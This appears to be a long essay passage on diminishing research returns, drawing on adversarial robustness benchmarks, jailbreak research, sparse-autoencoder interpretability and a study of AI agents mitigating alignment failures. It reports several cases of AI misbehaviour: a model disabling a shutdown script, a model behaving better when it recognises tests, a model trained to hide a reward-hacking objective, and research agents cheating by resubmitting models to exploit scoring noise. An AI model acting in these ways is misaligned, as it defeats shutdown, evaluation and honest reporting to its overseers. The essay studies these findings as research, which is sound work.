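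Researchers usually test adversarial robustness on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. Under the standard rule, an attacker may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Robust accuracy is the share of the 10,000 test images that a model still classifies correctly after automated attacks. The public leaderboard RobustBench includes an ordinary classifier that gets 94.78 per cent of unaltered images right and none of the attacked ones.

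The standard defence is adversarial training. For each training image, a program searches for the permitted change that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to classify the altered image correctly. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that, with the search, each training step takes about nine times as much computation.

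### Scores since 2018

The table shows the main records on RobustBench, plus one later result from outside it. Each gain is relative to the row above. Parameter counts marked ~ are estimates based on the network's design.

| Year | What was new | Robust accuracy | Gain (points) | Parameters (millions) | Extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 44.04% | – | ~46 | none |
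| 2019 | Better training objective | 53.08% | 9.0 | ~46 | none |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images | 59.53% | 6.5 | ~37 | real |
| 2020 | Larger network, tuned training | 65.87% | 6.3 | 267 | real |
| 2021 | Altered copies of training images | 66.56% | 0.7 | 267 | real |
| 2023 | Better synthetic images | 70.69% | 4.1 | 267 | 50 million synthetic |
| 2023 | Modified network | 71.07% | 0.4 | ~267 | 50 million synthetic |
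| 2024 | More efficient use of compute, and more of it | 73.71% | 2.6 | ~365 | 300 million synthetic |
| 2025 | Vision transformer (not on RobustBench) | 74.97% | 1.3 | ~300 | 50 million synthetic |

The best score rose by 10.9 points a year from 2018 to 2020 and by 2.0 points a year from 2020 to 2024. The 2024 record still led RobustBench in spring 2026. The last row comes from *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025).

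Robust models have also become more accurate on unaltered images, which robust accuracy does not measure. Making the 2018 model robust lowered its accuracy on these images to 87.14 per cent. The 2024 model classifies 93.68 per cent of them correctly, and Wu and colleagues report 95.76 per cent for theirs.

Paper counts roughly measure effort. Carlini (2018), a reading list that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini last updated in November 2019, mentions more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. About a year later, RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness* put the number above 2,000. Carlini's own list had reached 13,697 papers when he stopped updating it in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*.

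| Period | Papers added | Rise in best score (points) | Points per thousand papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to November 2019 | about 1,000 | 59.5 | about 60 |
| November 2019 to late 2020 | about 1,000 | 6.3 | about 6 |
| Late 2020 to September 2025 | about 11,700 | 7.8 | about 0.7 |

On these figures, progress per thousand papers in the last period was about a ninth of what it had been in the period before. But most of the papers were not about raising this score. A research group at Waseda University has continued Carlini's list with an automatic classifier, which found another 2,806 papers by September 2026. Few of the August 2026 titles mention adversarial training, and many concern chatbots, robots or malware detectors. If the share of papers aimed at the CIFAR-10 score also fell ninefold, progress per paper aimed at that score did not decline. The slowdown per year is therefore firmer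 evidence than the slowdown per paper, although it does not measure effort.

The scores also need checking. In *Are adversarial example defenses improving*, Carlini recalls examining, with two colleagues, the defences presented at a major conference in 2018. They found that the vast majority did not improve robustness and only made a model's weaknesses harder for standard attacks to find.

RobustBench reduces this problem by running the same attacks on every model, and several defences from 2019 and 2020 score below 2 per cent on it. Its scores can still be too high. One 2024 defence scored 75.28 per cent on the standard attacks but 73.10 per cent after a test tailored to it. A similar drop in Wu and colleagues' score would erase their 1.3-point lead over the 2024 record.

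### Gains from inside and outside the subfield

Some of the gains came from robustness research and others from work on different problems, such as generating realistic images.

Gains from better training objectives and network designs have shrunk. In 2019, a better objective added 9.0 points with the same network and no extra images, though the researchers tested it with changes of 7.9 instead of 8, which makes a small difference. A later objective, which RobustBench lists under 2024, added 0.4 points over an earlier model with the same network and number of synthetic images. The modified network of 2023 also added 0.4 points.

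*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* (Huang, 2023) gives a longer series of results, all obtained without extra data, which separates improvements in method from the effect of extra images. The best score rose from 44.04 per cent to 53.08, 53.42, 57.20, 60.07 and finally 61.10. The first improvement added 9 points and the next four added 8 between them. Part of those 8 points came from a much larger network, although Huang's own result, the last in the series, used a smaller network than the one before it (147 million parameters, down from 267 million). This pattern is what we would expect if easy results were running out.

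Synthetic images had a much larger effect. Wu and colleagues trained the same network on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. On a test slightly easier than the standard one, it scored 56.9 per cent when trained only on real images and 73.8 per cent when nine in ten were synthetic. The synthetic images came from a diffusion model, a type of image generator that other researchers had developed for general use.

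The quality of these images appears to matter more than their number. RobustBench lists three models that share a network design:

- A 2021 model trained with 1 million synthetic images scores 60.73 per cent.
- Another 2021 model, trained with 100 million, scores 63.38 per cent.
- A 2023 model trained with 20 million images from a better generator scores 67.31 per cent.

The record rose by only 0.7 points between late 2020 and the end of 2022, then jumped by 4.1 points when researchers used the better generator. Wu and colleagues also describe a period of stagnation that ended once researchers adopted diffusion models. Advances like this raise α, so fitting φ to the whole series with α held constant would underestimate how far the subfield's own ideas had run out.

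However, the outside advances needed further research before they worked. Transformers had reached only 57.58 per cent on RobustBench in 2022. Wu and colleagues needed synthetic images and a different optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the network's weights) to make theirs competitive. Their transformer classified only 75 per cent of unaltered images correctly with the optimiser that earlier robust networks used, compared with 94 per cent with the new one. Researchers had reason to try synthetic images because the 2019 result had shown that extra unlabelled images helped. Earlier robustness research had therefore made it easier to use an advance from elsewhere, and the sizes of the gains do not show this standing-on-shoulders effect.

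### What more compute would buy

If ideas from inside the subfield are bringing smaller gains, researchers might still make progress by training larger models on more data. Bartoldson and colleagues tested how far this could go. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million synthetic images, using image sets of seven different qualities. They then fitted equations such as this one, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images:

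loss = a/N^p + b/D^q + E

The loss measures how badly the model performs, and a, b, p, q and E are constants estimated from the results. Larger networks and more images shrink the first two terms but leave E unchanged, so the loss cannot fall below E. Better synthetic images lower E. The fitted value of E is 0.56 for one of the best image sets and 0.48 for a hypothetical set that perfectly matches real images.

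The equations showed that the previous record-holder's network was too large for the compute used to train it. With about the same compute, Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network less than a third of the size on more images and scored 71.59 per cent, up from 70.69 per cent. This gain came from a better method, which they adapted from research on language models.

They then used more compute. Their rule of thumb is 7,822 floating-point operations (FLOPs) per parameter for each image the model sees, which gives about 2 × 10^20 FLOPs for the 70.69 per cent model and 1.4 × 10^21 for their best model. Using seven times the compute therefore raised the score from 71.59 to 73.71 per cent, or about 0.8 points per doubling of compute.

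If this continues, scaling alone will require an impractical amount of compute. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that accuracy would level off near 90 per cent, which is about human performance, even with perfect synthetic images. They predict that reaching human performance would take roughly 10^30 FLOPs, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips. Compute would have to double 29 more times from their best model, with each doubling adding just under 0.6 percentage points on average.

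This estimate extends the fitted curve across almost nine orders of magnitude, so the exact figure is very uncertain. The curve also describes how robustness improves with compute when methods stay the same, so it is not evidence about φ. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that substantial progress requires more efficient training algorithms and better network designs, but their study doesn't show how much effort those would take.

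### Exhausted ideas or an exhausted measure?

Gains in a score that has a ceiling must eventually shrink, however many good ideas remain. Bartoldson and colleagues estimated the ceiling for adversarial robustness by asking three people to classify the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best model. If people would have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy across all 10,000 images would be 90.46 per cent.

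People fell short of 100 per cent because some of the attacked images no longer matched their labels. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of them invalid. In 39 per cent of these, the attack had produced a recognisable picture of something else, so a classifier that labelled what the image now showed was marked wrong. Most of the people made the same mistake as the model on these images.

We can allow for the ceiling by measuring how much of the gap to 90.46 per cent researchers closed each year.

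| Period | Points gained per year | Share of remaining gap closed per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | 10.9 | 27% |
| 2020–2024 | 2.0 | 9% |

Progress slowed about 5.6-fold when measured in points, but only threefold when measured as a share of the remaining gap to the ceiling. The ceiling therefore explains some of the slowdown but probably not all, especially since the number of papers was growing.

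Removing the invalid images barely changes the gap between the best model and humans. The model's score rises from 73.71 to 79.49 per cent and the human average from 90.46 to 96.46, so the model remains about 17 points behind. The human figures are approximate, since all three people belonged to the research team and the attacks had targeted the model, not them. But they suggest that models could still improve on this measure in 2024, so we can't dismiss the slowdown as a flaw in the test.

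Another weakness of the measure is that a higher score does not make a model more reliable in general. In *RobustBench*, a guide to the leaderboard's software, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of images with heavy fog added. An ordinary classifier gets 74.4 per cent of them right, while the 2019 model that scored 59.53 per cent against attacks gets only 31.1 per cent. They add that adversarial training helps on average across various kinds of image corruption. Even so, there could be plenty of ideas for protecting a classifier in fog that would have no effect on the CIFAR-10 record.

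### Have the problems become harder, or just different?

Much of the subfield has moved on to language models. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, first released in 2025, Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr argue that this shift has made progress harder. The 2026 conference version has a blunter title, *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They give three reasons.

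The new problems are harder to define. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if a small change to the image makes the classifier give the wrong label. Jailbreaks, which are inputs meant to get a language model to bypass its safeguards, succeed if the answer is harmful, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. Attackers also face no natural limit, since they can write anything and may even be able to retrain the model.

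Robustness is harder to achieve for text than for images. Programs can search efficiently for damaging changes to an image because pixel values vary almost continuously. Text comes in separate units, so similar searches work little better than random guessing, and human experts still find the strongest attacks. Defenders therefore can't automatically generate the worst cases for text and train against them, as they do with images.

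Finally, the results are harder to evaluate. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, but these judges make mistakes and attackers can fool them. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so a later team may not be able to repeat an experiment.

These obstacles come from a change in the problem, as the third view predicts, not from used-up ideas, and they lower α instead of φ. If depletion were responsible, the first people to work on jailbreaks would have had an easier time than those who came later, but the lack of a definition of harm hindered both groups equally.

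The change also made earlier results less useful. Machine unlearning, for example, originally meant making a model indistinguishable from one that had never seen a particular training example, and researchers found exact solutions. With language models, the goal is often to remove knowledge of a whole topic, such as bioweapons, while preserving related knowledge of biology. The earlier solutions are still correct, but they don't apply when nobody can say which training examples contain the knowledge. In terms of the equation, part of the stock A has become irrelevant.

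Rando and colleagues call the older image problem largely unsolved after a decade of work, and depletion of easy results remains a possible explanation. Researchers are still working on the problem. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, for example, appeared in March 2026.

Rando and colleagues also discuss the objection that researchers chose the harder problems. Researchers could have studied jailbreaks in which the attacker may add only a fixed number of words, but most preferred to study realistic attackers. If so, the subfield could recover some easy results by choosing narrower problems, and we should see large early gains on a new benchmark, like those on CIFAR-10 between 2018 and 2020. Rando and colleagues recommend well-defined sub-problems for scientific work, though they warn that these may be hard too. Some researchers may already be working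 on narrower problems. The August 2026 titles on Waseda University's list include a comparison of jailbreaks under a shared limit on queries and a defence with certified bounds for long conversations.

Another objection is that the subfield is making progress because newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true of average attacks but say that resistance to the strongest attacks has barely improved. Suppose a new defence cuts the average attack's chance of success from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. An attacker who can make 500 independent attempts still has a 99 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

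Companies might reduce the threat from such attackers by combining several safeguards, such as filters on a model's inputs and outputs. Rando and colleagues agree that this protects users, but worry that outsiders cannot test these systems thoroughly, particularly when companies keep the details secret. The safeguards could then work well while giving other researchers little to build on, which would weaken the standing-on-shoulders effect even if plenty of easy results remained.

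## Mechanistic interpretability: exhausted methods or reusable tools?

Mechanistic interpretability has no equivalent of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, since researchers have no agreed way to measure how much of a network's computation they have explained. But they have documented the rise and partial abandonment of one of their main methods, the sparse autoencoder. This record can help us tell whether the method ran out of easy results or never worked well, and whether later researchers could reuse what it produced.

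### Two hundred problems for newcomers

At the end of 2022, Neel Nanda's *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* described the subfield as very young and "full of low-hanging fruit". Nanda graded the problems by difficulty and guessed that a beginner with some preparation could finish the easiest in a few days to two weeks, while harder ones might take an intern two or three months. One of the problems was to work out how a single neuron computes its output in a one-layer language model. As far as he knew, nobody had done it.

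Some problems on Nanda's list were easy because beginners could study small models or models that other people had already trained, and because Nanda had written a software library, TransformerLens, that made the basic operations quick. He chose the problems he thought newcomers could most easily make progress on, so the list doesn't show what share of the subfield's problems were easy.

The subfield grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Nanda. In July 2024, Nanda added a note to his list that he no longer recommended it as a reliable source of problems worth working on. He said the list was out of date; for example, it did not discuss sparse autoencoders, which he considered one of the more interesting areas. He did not say that people had solved the problems. This fits the third view, in which old problems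 lose their importance before researchers have exhausted them. Eight months later, his own team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

As a language model reads text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every word or part of a word. Most of these numbers don't correspond to a single concept. The usual explanation is superposition, which means the model represents more concepts than there are numbers in the activation. Each concept is then a pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap.

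A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that tries to separate the patterns. It takes an activation x and produces an approximation x̂ by adding up a few features from a large dictionary of M features:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M

Each d is a fixed pattern, each f is the strength of that pattern in the current activation (zero or more), and b is a constant. In a standard version, training minimises this loss:

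loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + c(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_M)

The first term is the squared error of the approximation. The second is a penalty equal to c times the total strength of the active features. Suppose no features are active, and activating one at strength 2 would reduce the squared error from 10 to 4. Using the feature would lower the loss from 10 to 6 if c is 1, but raise it to 12 if c is 4. A higher c therefore gives shorter but less accurate descriptions. Some later versions penalise the number of active features instead of their total strength.

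Researchers then have to find out what each feature represents, usually by reading the texts that activate it most or by asking another AI model to do so.

Anthropic published the first widely noticed results in October 2023, in *Towards Monosemanticity*. Its researchers extracted more than 4,000 features, including some for Arabic script and DNA sequences, from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. *Scaling Monosemanticity*, published in May 2024, extracted up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. When the researchers increased the strength of a feature representing the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept bringing up the bridge.

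These papers showed that the method could find recognisable concepts and still worked on a large model. It was harder to tell whether the features were the ones the model used, because nobody had a list of the true features to compare them with. *Towards Monosemanticity* started a line of research in which teams mostly compared autoencoders by how accurately they approximated activations with a given number of active features.

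*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that this measure can mislead. In an artificial setting where the true features were known, three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them while explaining about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

A high average score for how understandable the features are can also be misleading. Suppose a dictionary has 100,000 features for activations of 3,584 numbers. If 96,416 features each respond to one specific pair of words, and the other 3,584 carry all the information in a form nobody can read, then 96 per cent of the features are understandable but the dictionary explains almost nothing. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, in Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, use a general version of this example to argue that frequently active features should count for more.

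### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues reported a test on a practical task, detecting harmful user requests to an AI model. They used Gemma 2, an open model with 9 billion parameters, and autoencoders that the model's developer had already released for it as GemmaScope.

The simpler method was a linear probe, which learns a weight for each number in an activation from labelled examples and uses the weighted sum as a score. The team compared it with probes that could use only one or a few autoencoder features.

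They trained the probes on 4,046 requests and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Some test requests contained harmful text but were harmless, such as those that only asked the model to repeat the text in capital letters. The team expected the autoencoder probes to handle the differences between training and test requests better, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to learn accidental patterns.

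The linear probe scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar requests. A score of 1 means that every harmful request ranks above every harmless one, and guessing would score 0.5. No single autoencoder feature could fit even the training data well. Probes with about 20 features did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

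The autoencoders caused part of the problem by discarding relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the GemmaScope approximations instead of the original activations, its score fell by less than 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

The test was in some ways unfair to the autoencoders. The linear probe scored 0.999, so they could hardly have done better. The team had also used the autoencoders to find flaws in the data, which helped the probe. One of the best features for separating harmful from harmless requests responded to question marks, because only the harmless set contained questions. The team removed such differences before the comparison. Otherwise, the linear probe would presumably have learned them and done worse on new data.

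In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) had looked for conditions that favoured autoencoders by testing them on classification tasks with few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels or differences between training and test data. Autoencoders sometimes beat simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of those methods brought no consistent improvement.

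Smith and colleagues also discuss results from Anthropic on detecting misuse of biology and from Apollo Research on detecting deception. AxBench, a benchmark from early 2025, covers steering, or changing a model's internal activity to change what it writes. The table collects these comparisons.

| Task | Simpler method | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting harmful requests in unfamiliar forms | Linear probe | Probe better |
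| Classifying text under difficult conditions | Standard classifiers | Autoencoders better only occasionally |
| Detecting misuse of biology | Linear probe | Autoencoders slightly better |
| Detecting deceptive behaviour | Linear probe | Probe better |
| Steering a model towards a concept | Asking for it in the prompt | Prompt better |
| Finding accidental patterns in a dataset | Reading the texts that most activate a linear probe | About equal |

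Smith and colleagues did not consider any single one of these results decisive. They argued that if autoencoders were a large step forward, it should be easier to find important tasks on which they beat simpler methods. They decided to give basic research on autoencoders lower priority and suggested that the subfield had invested too much in it. But they kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for investigating unexplained failures.

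### The pragmatic turn and its critics

Later in 2025, the same team described a broader change of direction in Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would instead work on specific safety problems, try the simplest methods first and measure progress on tasks with a clear outcome. Wiblin reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious vision for the subfield "probably dead".

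The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests fell to 0 per cent, partly because it had become better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's activations on a single pair of prompts and found a pattern associated with this recognition. When they subtracted the pattern, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8 per cent of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this much simpler method, despite years of work on them.

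Another example needed no access to the model's internals. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The team read the model's written reasoning, which suggested that it was confused about whether the maths or the shutdown took priority. When the prompt stated that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

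Both results took little work compared with building better autoencoders, and both concern behaviour that earlier models rarely showed. The team says in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that newer topics have more easy results, and that it is much easier to have a large effect by studying reasoning models than autoencoders. In the model of research cycles, researchers face this same choice and leave a field once a new one offers more.

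However, the team's approach would favour easy results in any case. The team aims to learn within about two weeks whether a line of research is promising, and to drop it if there are no encouraging signs. A subfield that works this way will report many quick successes, even if the problems that matter most take years.

One reader similarly objected that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be used, and would have struggled to justify them by results expected within ten years. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. The team accepts that undirected research may produce the most important insights and thinks some researchers should continue it, but expects that too many will choose it because they enjoy it.

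*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different problem. Studying a model's internals takes a lot of resources, so if researchers have to beat methods that ignore the internals, the surviving projects will be those that improve a score, whether or not they explain anything. Suppose one project raises a detector's accuracy from 95 to 97 per cent without explaining how, and another finds a general principle but leaves accuracy at 95. The first looks better on the task, but the second may do more to make later results easier to get.

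In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao rejects the claim that the original goal has failed. He says researchers have found increasingly simple circuits (the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) that faithfully describe what the network does, and that many promising approaches remain. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* takes a third position, arguing that pragmatists are right to test their work against actual behaviour and data, but that both sides are missing something.

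Some critics thought the pragmatists had changed their minds too late. One commenter called the outcome entirely foreseeable and linked to a survey Hendrycks co-wrote in 2022, which gave transparency its lowest tractability score. Nanda published his list of problems the same year. Hendrycks and Nanda could both have been right, since the subfield might have offered many easy problems but no good route to its main goal.

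### What later researchers reused

Even the negative results depended on earlier work. Smith and colleagues started from the released GemmaScope autoencoders and found that training them further on chat data worked about as well as training new ones from scratch. Without GemmaScope, they would have had to build their own autoencoders before they could learn that autoencoders didn't help.

Circuit tracing builds on autoencoders more directly. It uses transcoders, related networks that approximate a layer's computation instead of just the activation at one point. Researchers calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones and draw the connections as an attribution graph, which lets them follow a computation through the model for a particular prompt. In 2025, Anthropic used circuit tracing to show that a model writing a rhyming couplet had chosen possible rhyme words before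 it began the second line. Google DeepMind counts the discovery of such planning among the successes of autoencoders and their relatives.

Transcoders share several weaknesses with autoencoders because both approximate the model with a dictionary of features, so Smith and colleagues were pessimistic about them. But *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends attribution graphs as a standard tool once someone has trained the transcoders they rely on. The initial training takes the most resources, and other researchers don't have to repeat it.

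A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, draws less on autoencoders. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) introduced the method, which lists words that a model's current internal activity makes it more likely to output, even if it doesn't output them.

They first calculate how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ would affect the final layer, at the same position in the text and at later ones. The resulting table of sensitivities is a Jacobian matrix. They average it over positions and over 1,000 prompts to get a single matrix J_ℓ for each layer. For an activation h_ℓ, the score for each word is then

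scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

Here norm is a standard rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix the model uses to turn its final activation into scores for possible next words. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one prompt and keep the model's general tendency to say a word.

Most of the ingredients already existed. The logit lens (2020) applied W_U directly to earlier layers, and the tuned lens (2023) added a correction for each layer. Also in 2023, Evan Hernandez and colleagues averaged Jacobians over a few examples to capture single relations, such as which instrument a musician plays.

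| Method | How it treats an activation from a middle layer | What the Jacobian lens took from it |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Reads it as if it came from the final layer | Reading activations as words |
| Tuned lens | Corrects it with a matrix trained to predict the model's output | One correction per layer |
| Hernandez and colleagues' method | Applies an averaged Jacobian for one relation | Averaging Jacobians |

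The new combination fixed a weakness in each lens. The logit lens gives poor results in early layers because activations there have a different format from those in the final layer. The tuned lens tends to skip to the model's final answer instead of showing the steps before it, because it is trained to predict that answer.

In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model answered. When they replaced the internal pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps moved the new word into the model's five most likely answers 88 per cent of the time. This is evidence that the patterns affect what the model says.

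They then applied the lens to a model that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden objective. That model tried to please the automated judges used in its training by exploiting their supposed biases, and hid this from users. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 readings even on unrelated questions, such as a multiplication problem. These words never appeared in a version without the hidden objective, and the logit lens did not reveal them in the model with the objective.

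This was an easier test than a real investigation, because the researchers knew the objective and could choose which words to count. Someone who did not know it would have had to notice two words among many ordinary ones like "assistant" and "chat". But the experiment took far fewer resources because a suitable model already existed.

The Jacobian lens also takes relatively few resources to use. For Gemma 2, whose activations have 3,584 numbers, it would need a matrix of about 13 million numbers per layer. An autoencoder with 131,000 features needs about 940 million, or 73 times as many. Someone still has to interpret the autoencoder's features, whereas the lens produces words. These figures compare only size, and the difference in the compute needed to produce the lens and the autoencoder could be larger or smaller.

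In return, the lens covers less. It can only identify concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Its output is mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and people can't make sense of some of the later readings either. Gurnee and colleagues used autoencoder features to check the lens's coverage and found that only a small fraction of them matched patterns the lens can detect. Autoencoders therefore remained useful as a second measurement, even though the lens did not depend on them.

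Other people could try the lens almost immediately. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an explainer by an outside author, reproduces a small example on an open model. Neuronpedia, a website where researchers already looked up autoencoder features, also provides the lens's readings for open models.

### Used up, or never good enough?

If the easy results from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had run out, we would expect early applications to have beaten simpler methods by more than later ones did. The record suggests instead that the early advantage came from weak comparisons, much as many early defences against adversarial examples only seemed to work. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study by Kantamneni and Engels, describes promising results that repeatedly disappeared when the researchers looked harder for a strong alternative.

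This kind of correction can look like depletion even when output is rising. Suppose researchers report ten useful applications of a method in its first year and five in its second, after adopting stronger comparisons. The supply of easy results seems to have halved, but if seven of the first ten would have failed the stronger comparisons, the number of useful applications rose from three to five.

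Researchers could also still improve autoencoders with little effort when the Google DeepMind team cut back its work on them. Smith and colleagues largely eliminated the common fault of features being active too often to mean anything by adding a single term to the training penalty. They also praise Matryoshka autoencoders, in which a fairly small change greatly reduced another fault, where a specific feature such as "snake" takes over cases that a general feature such as "animal" should cover. But such improvements helped less with the tasks that researchers cared about than the team had hoped.

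As with computer chips, the choice of unit matters. Autoencoder research was making steady progress in the accuracy of its approximations but had made little in success on practical tasks. Google DeepMind says that it learned little about the method's promise in the first six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, and that it could have progressed much faster by measuring performance on practical tasks from the start.

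Autoencoders are best at revealing things nobody thought to look for, and easy discoveries of this kind could still be running out. Researchers have used autoencoders to find planning, hidden goals and a model's representation of which people and places it can recall facts about. Nobody has measured how much effort each discovery took, so we can't tell whether later ones were harder.

The case for depletion is stronger for the subfield's original aim, a nearly complete description of a network. After years of partial successes, Google DeepMind still considers this far out of reach. It lists obstacles such as concepts spread across several layers and networks that compensate when researchers disable one of their parts. These problems existed before anyone gave up on autoencoders, and easier results have not removed them. But the goal has also become harder, because researchers now want to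 explain agents that use tools and reason at length, which are more complicated than the models on Nanda's list.

The Jacobian lens is evidence against a general shortage of ideas, since its main ingredients had been public for about three years before anyone combined them in this way. The idea may still not have been easy to find, because a method that is simple to use can take a lot of research to develop. Some of its most interesting uses also required better models. For example, when Gurnee and colleagues told models to think about something while copying an unrelated sentence, the lens tended to detect the requested thought more often in larger models.

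## Automated researchers and the returns to cheap attempts

A subfield's history happens only once, and its problems, measures and researchers change along the way. AI agents that do research allow a more controlled test of whether easy results run out. Experimenters can give them one problem, one body of literature and one scoring method, then record what each of several hundred attempts adds. The same AI model makes every attempt, so a slowdown can't be due to less able researchers joining.

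### 1,601 attempts at ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents to fix ten problems by further training a model. The problems were sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief), jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data the model processes), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty.

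For each problem, four agents first surveyed existing methods. Five others, all running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how well it worked. After an AI monitor approved the code, the agent trained a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and a separate program scored the result. The agents could not see the test questions or use a stronger model to write training data.

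The score combined three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed, then took the geometric mean. A method that closed 80, 40 and 10 per cent of three gaps would score 32 per cent, and one that made no progress on even one benchmark would score zero. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose, since all ten methods made the model somewhat worse at following instructions.

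The agents made progress on all ten problems, but much more on some than on others. The best method closed 82 per cent of the gap for deception and 26 per cent for sycophancy. The top-scoring method for each problem also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had not been told about. Chen and colleagues then used Petri, a tool in which one AI model tries to provoke bad behaviour from another over several turns and a judge rates the worst of it from 1 to 10. The rating fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, and from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The methods still helped when applied to models up to 4.7 times as large.

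For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not revise their proposals after seeing results. The agents' figure was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflates it. On three of the seven problems, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the check on general abilities, so the agents needed only one modest success to win. The strongest researchers at AI companies might have done better than the people recruited.

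### How quickly the gains shrank

The study does measure returns to further attempts. Averaged over the ten problems, the best score reached about 80 per cent of its final value in the first quarter of a run. It would have reached only 25 per cent if every attempt had added the same amount.

This is close to logarithmic returns. If the 150 attempts had been independent random draws, we would expect about 5.6 of them to set a new record, with 4.2 of those records (75 per cent) in the first quarter of the attempts. But the resemblance may be partly accidental. A run scores zero until some method improves every benchmark at once, so its first success can be a large jump.

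Measurement error also makes the best score rise with the number of attempts. If all 150 methods had a true score of 20 and the error had a standard deviation of 2, the best measured score would average about 25. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent tried to exploit measurement error by resubmitting the same model to get a higher score.

In two longer experiments, 12 agents worked for a week on ten kinds of misbehaviour at once, using larger models and Petri ratings instead of benchmarks. A score of 20 could mean that all ten improved by about a fifth of the possible amount.

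| Time | Best score, 32-billion-parameter model | Best score, 72-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| 1 day | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| 3 days | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| 7 days | 21.6 | 38.7 |

The smaller model gained about 1.6 points per doubling of time on average, which roughly fits logarithmic returns. The larger model gained almost as much in the second and third days combined as in the first, then nothing. Of the 227 scored versions of the larger model, the agents submitted 112 after the best one. This is only weak evidence that improvements had run out, because even if the scores were independent random draws, the best would have about an even chance of coming in the first half.

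One version of the smaller model scored 48.0, more than twice the winner's score, but Chen and colleagues rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. How soon easy gains run out therefore depends partly on what else researchers insist on preserving.

Later gains in the benchmark score may also have been worth less. For prompt injection, a method from the middle of the ranking improved the Petri rating by 6.2 points, compared with 6.6 for the winner. For deception, the middle method did about as well as the winner. Chen and colleagues suggest that the benchmarks may stop being a useful guide beyond some point, that small models may have little room left to improve, or that returns may be logarithmic. They tested only four methods on each of two problems, too few to decide between these explanations.

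### Repeated ideas and shared findings

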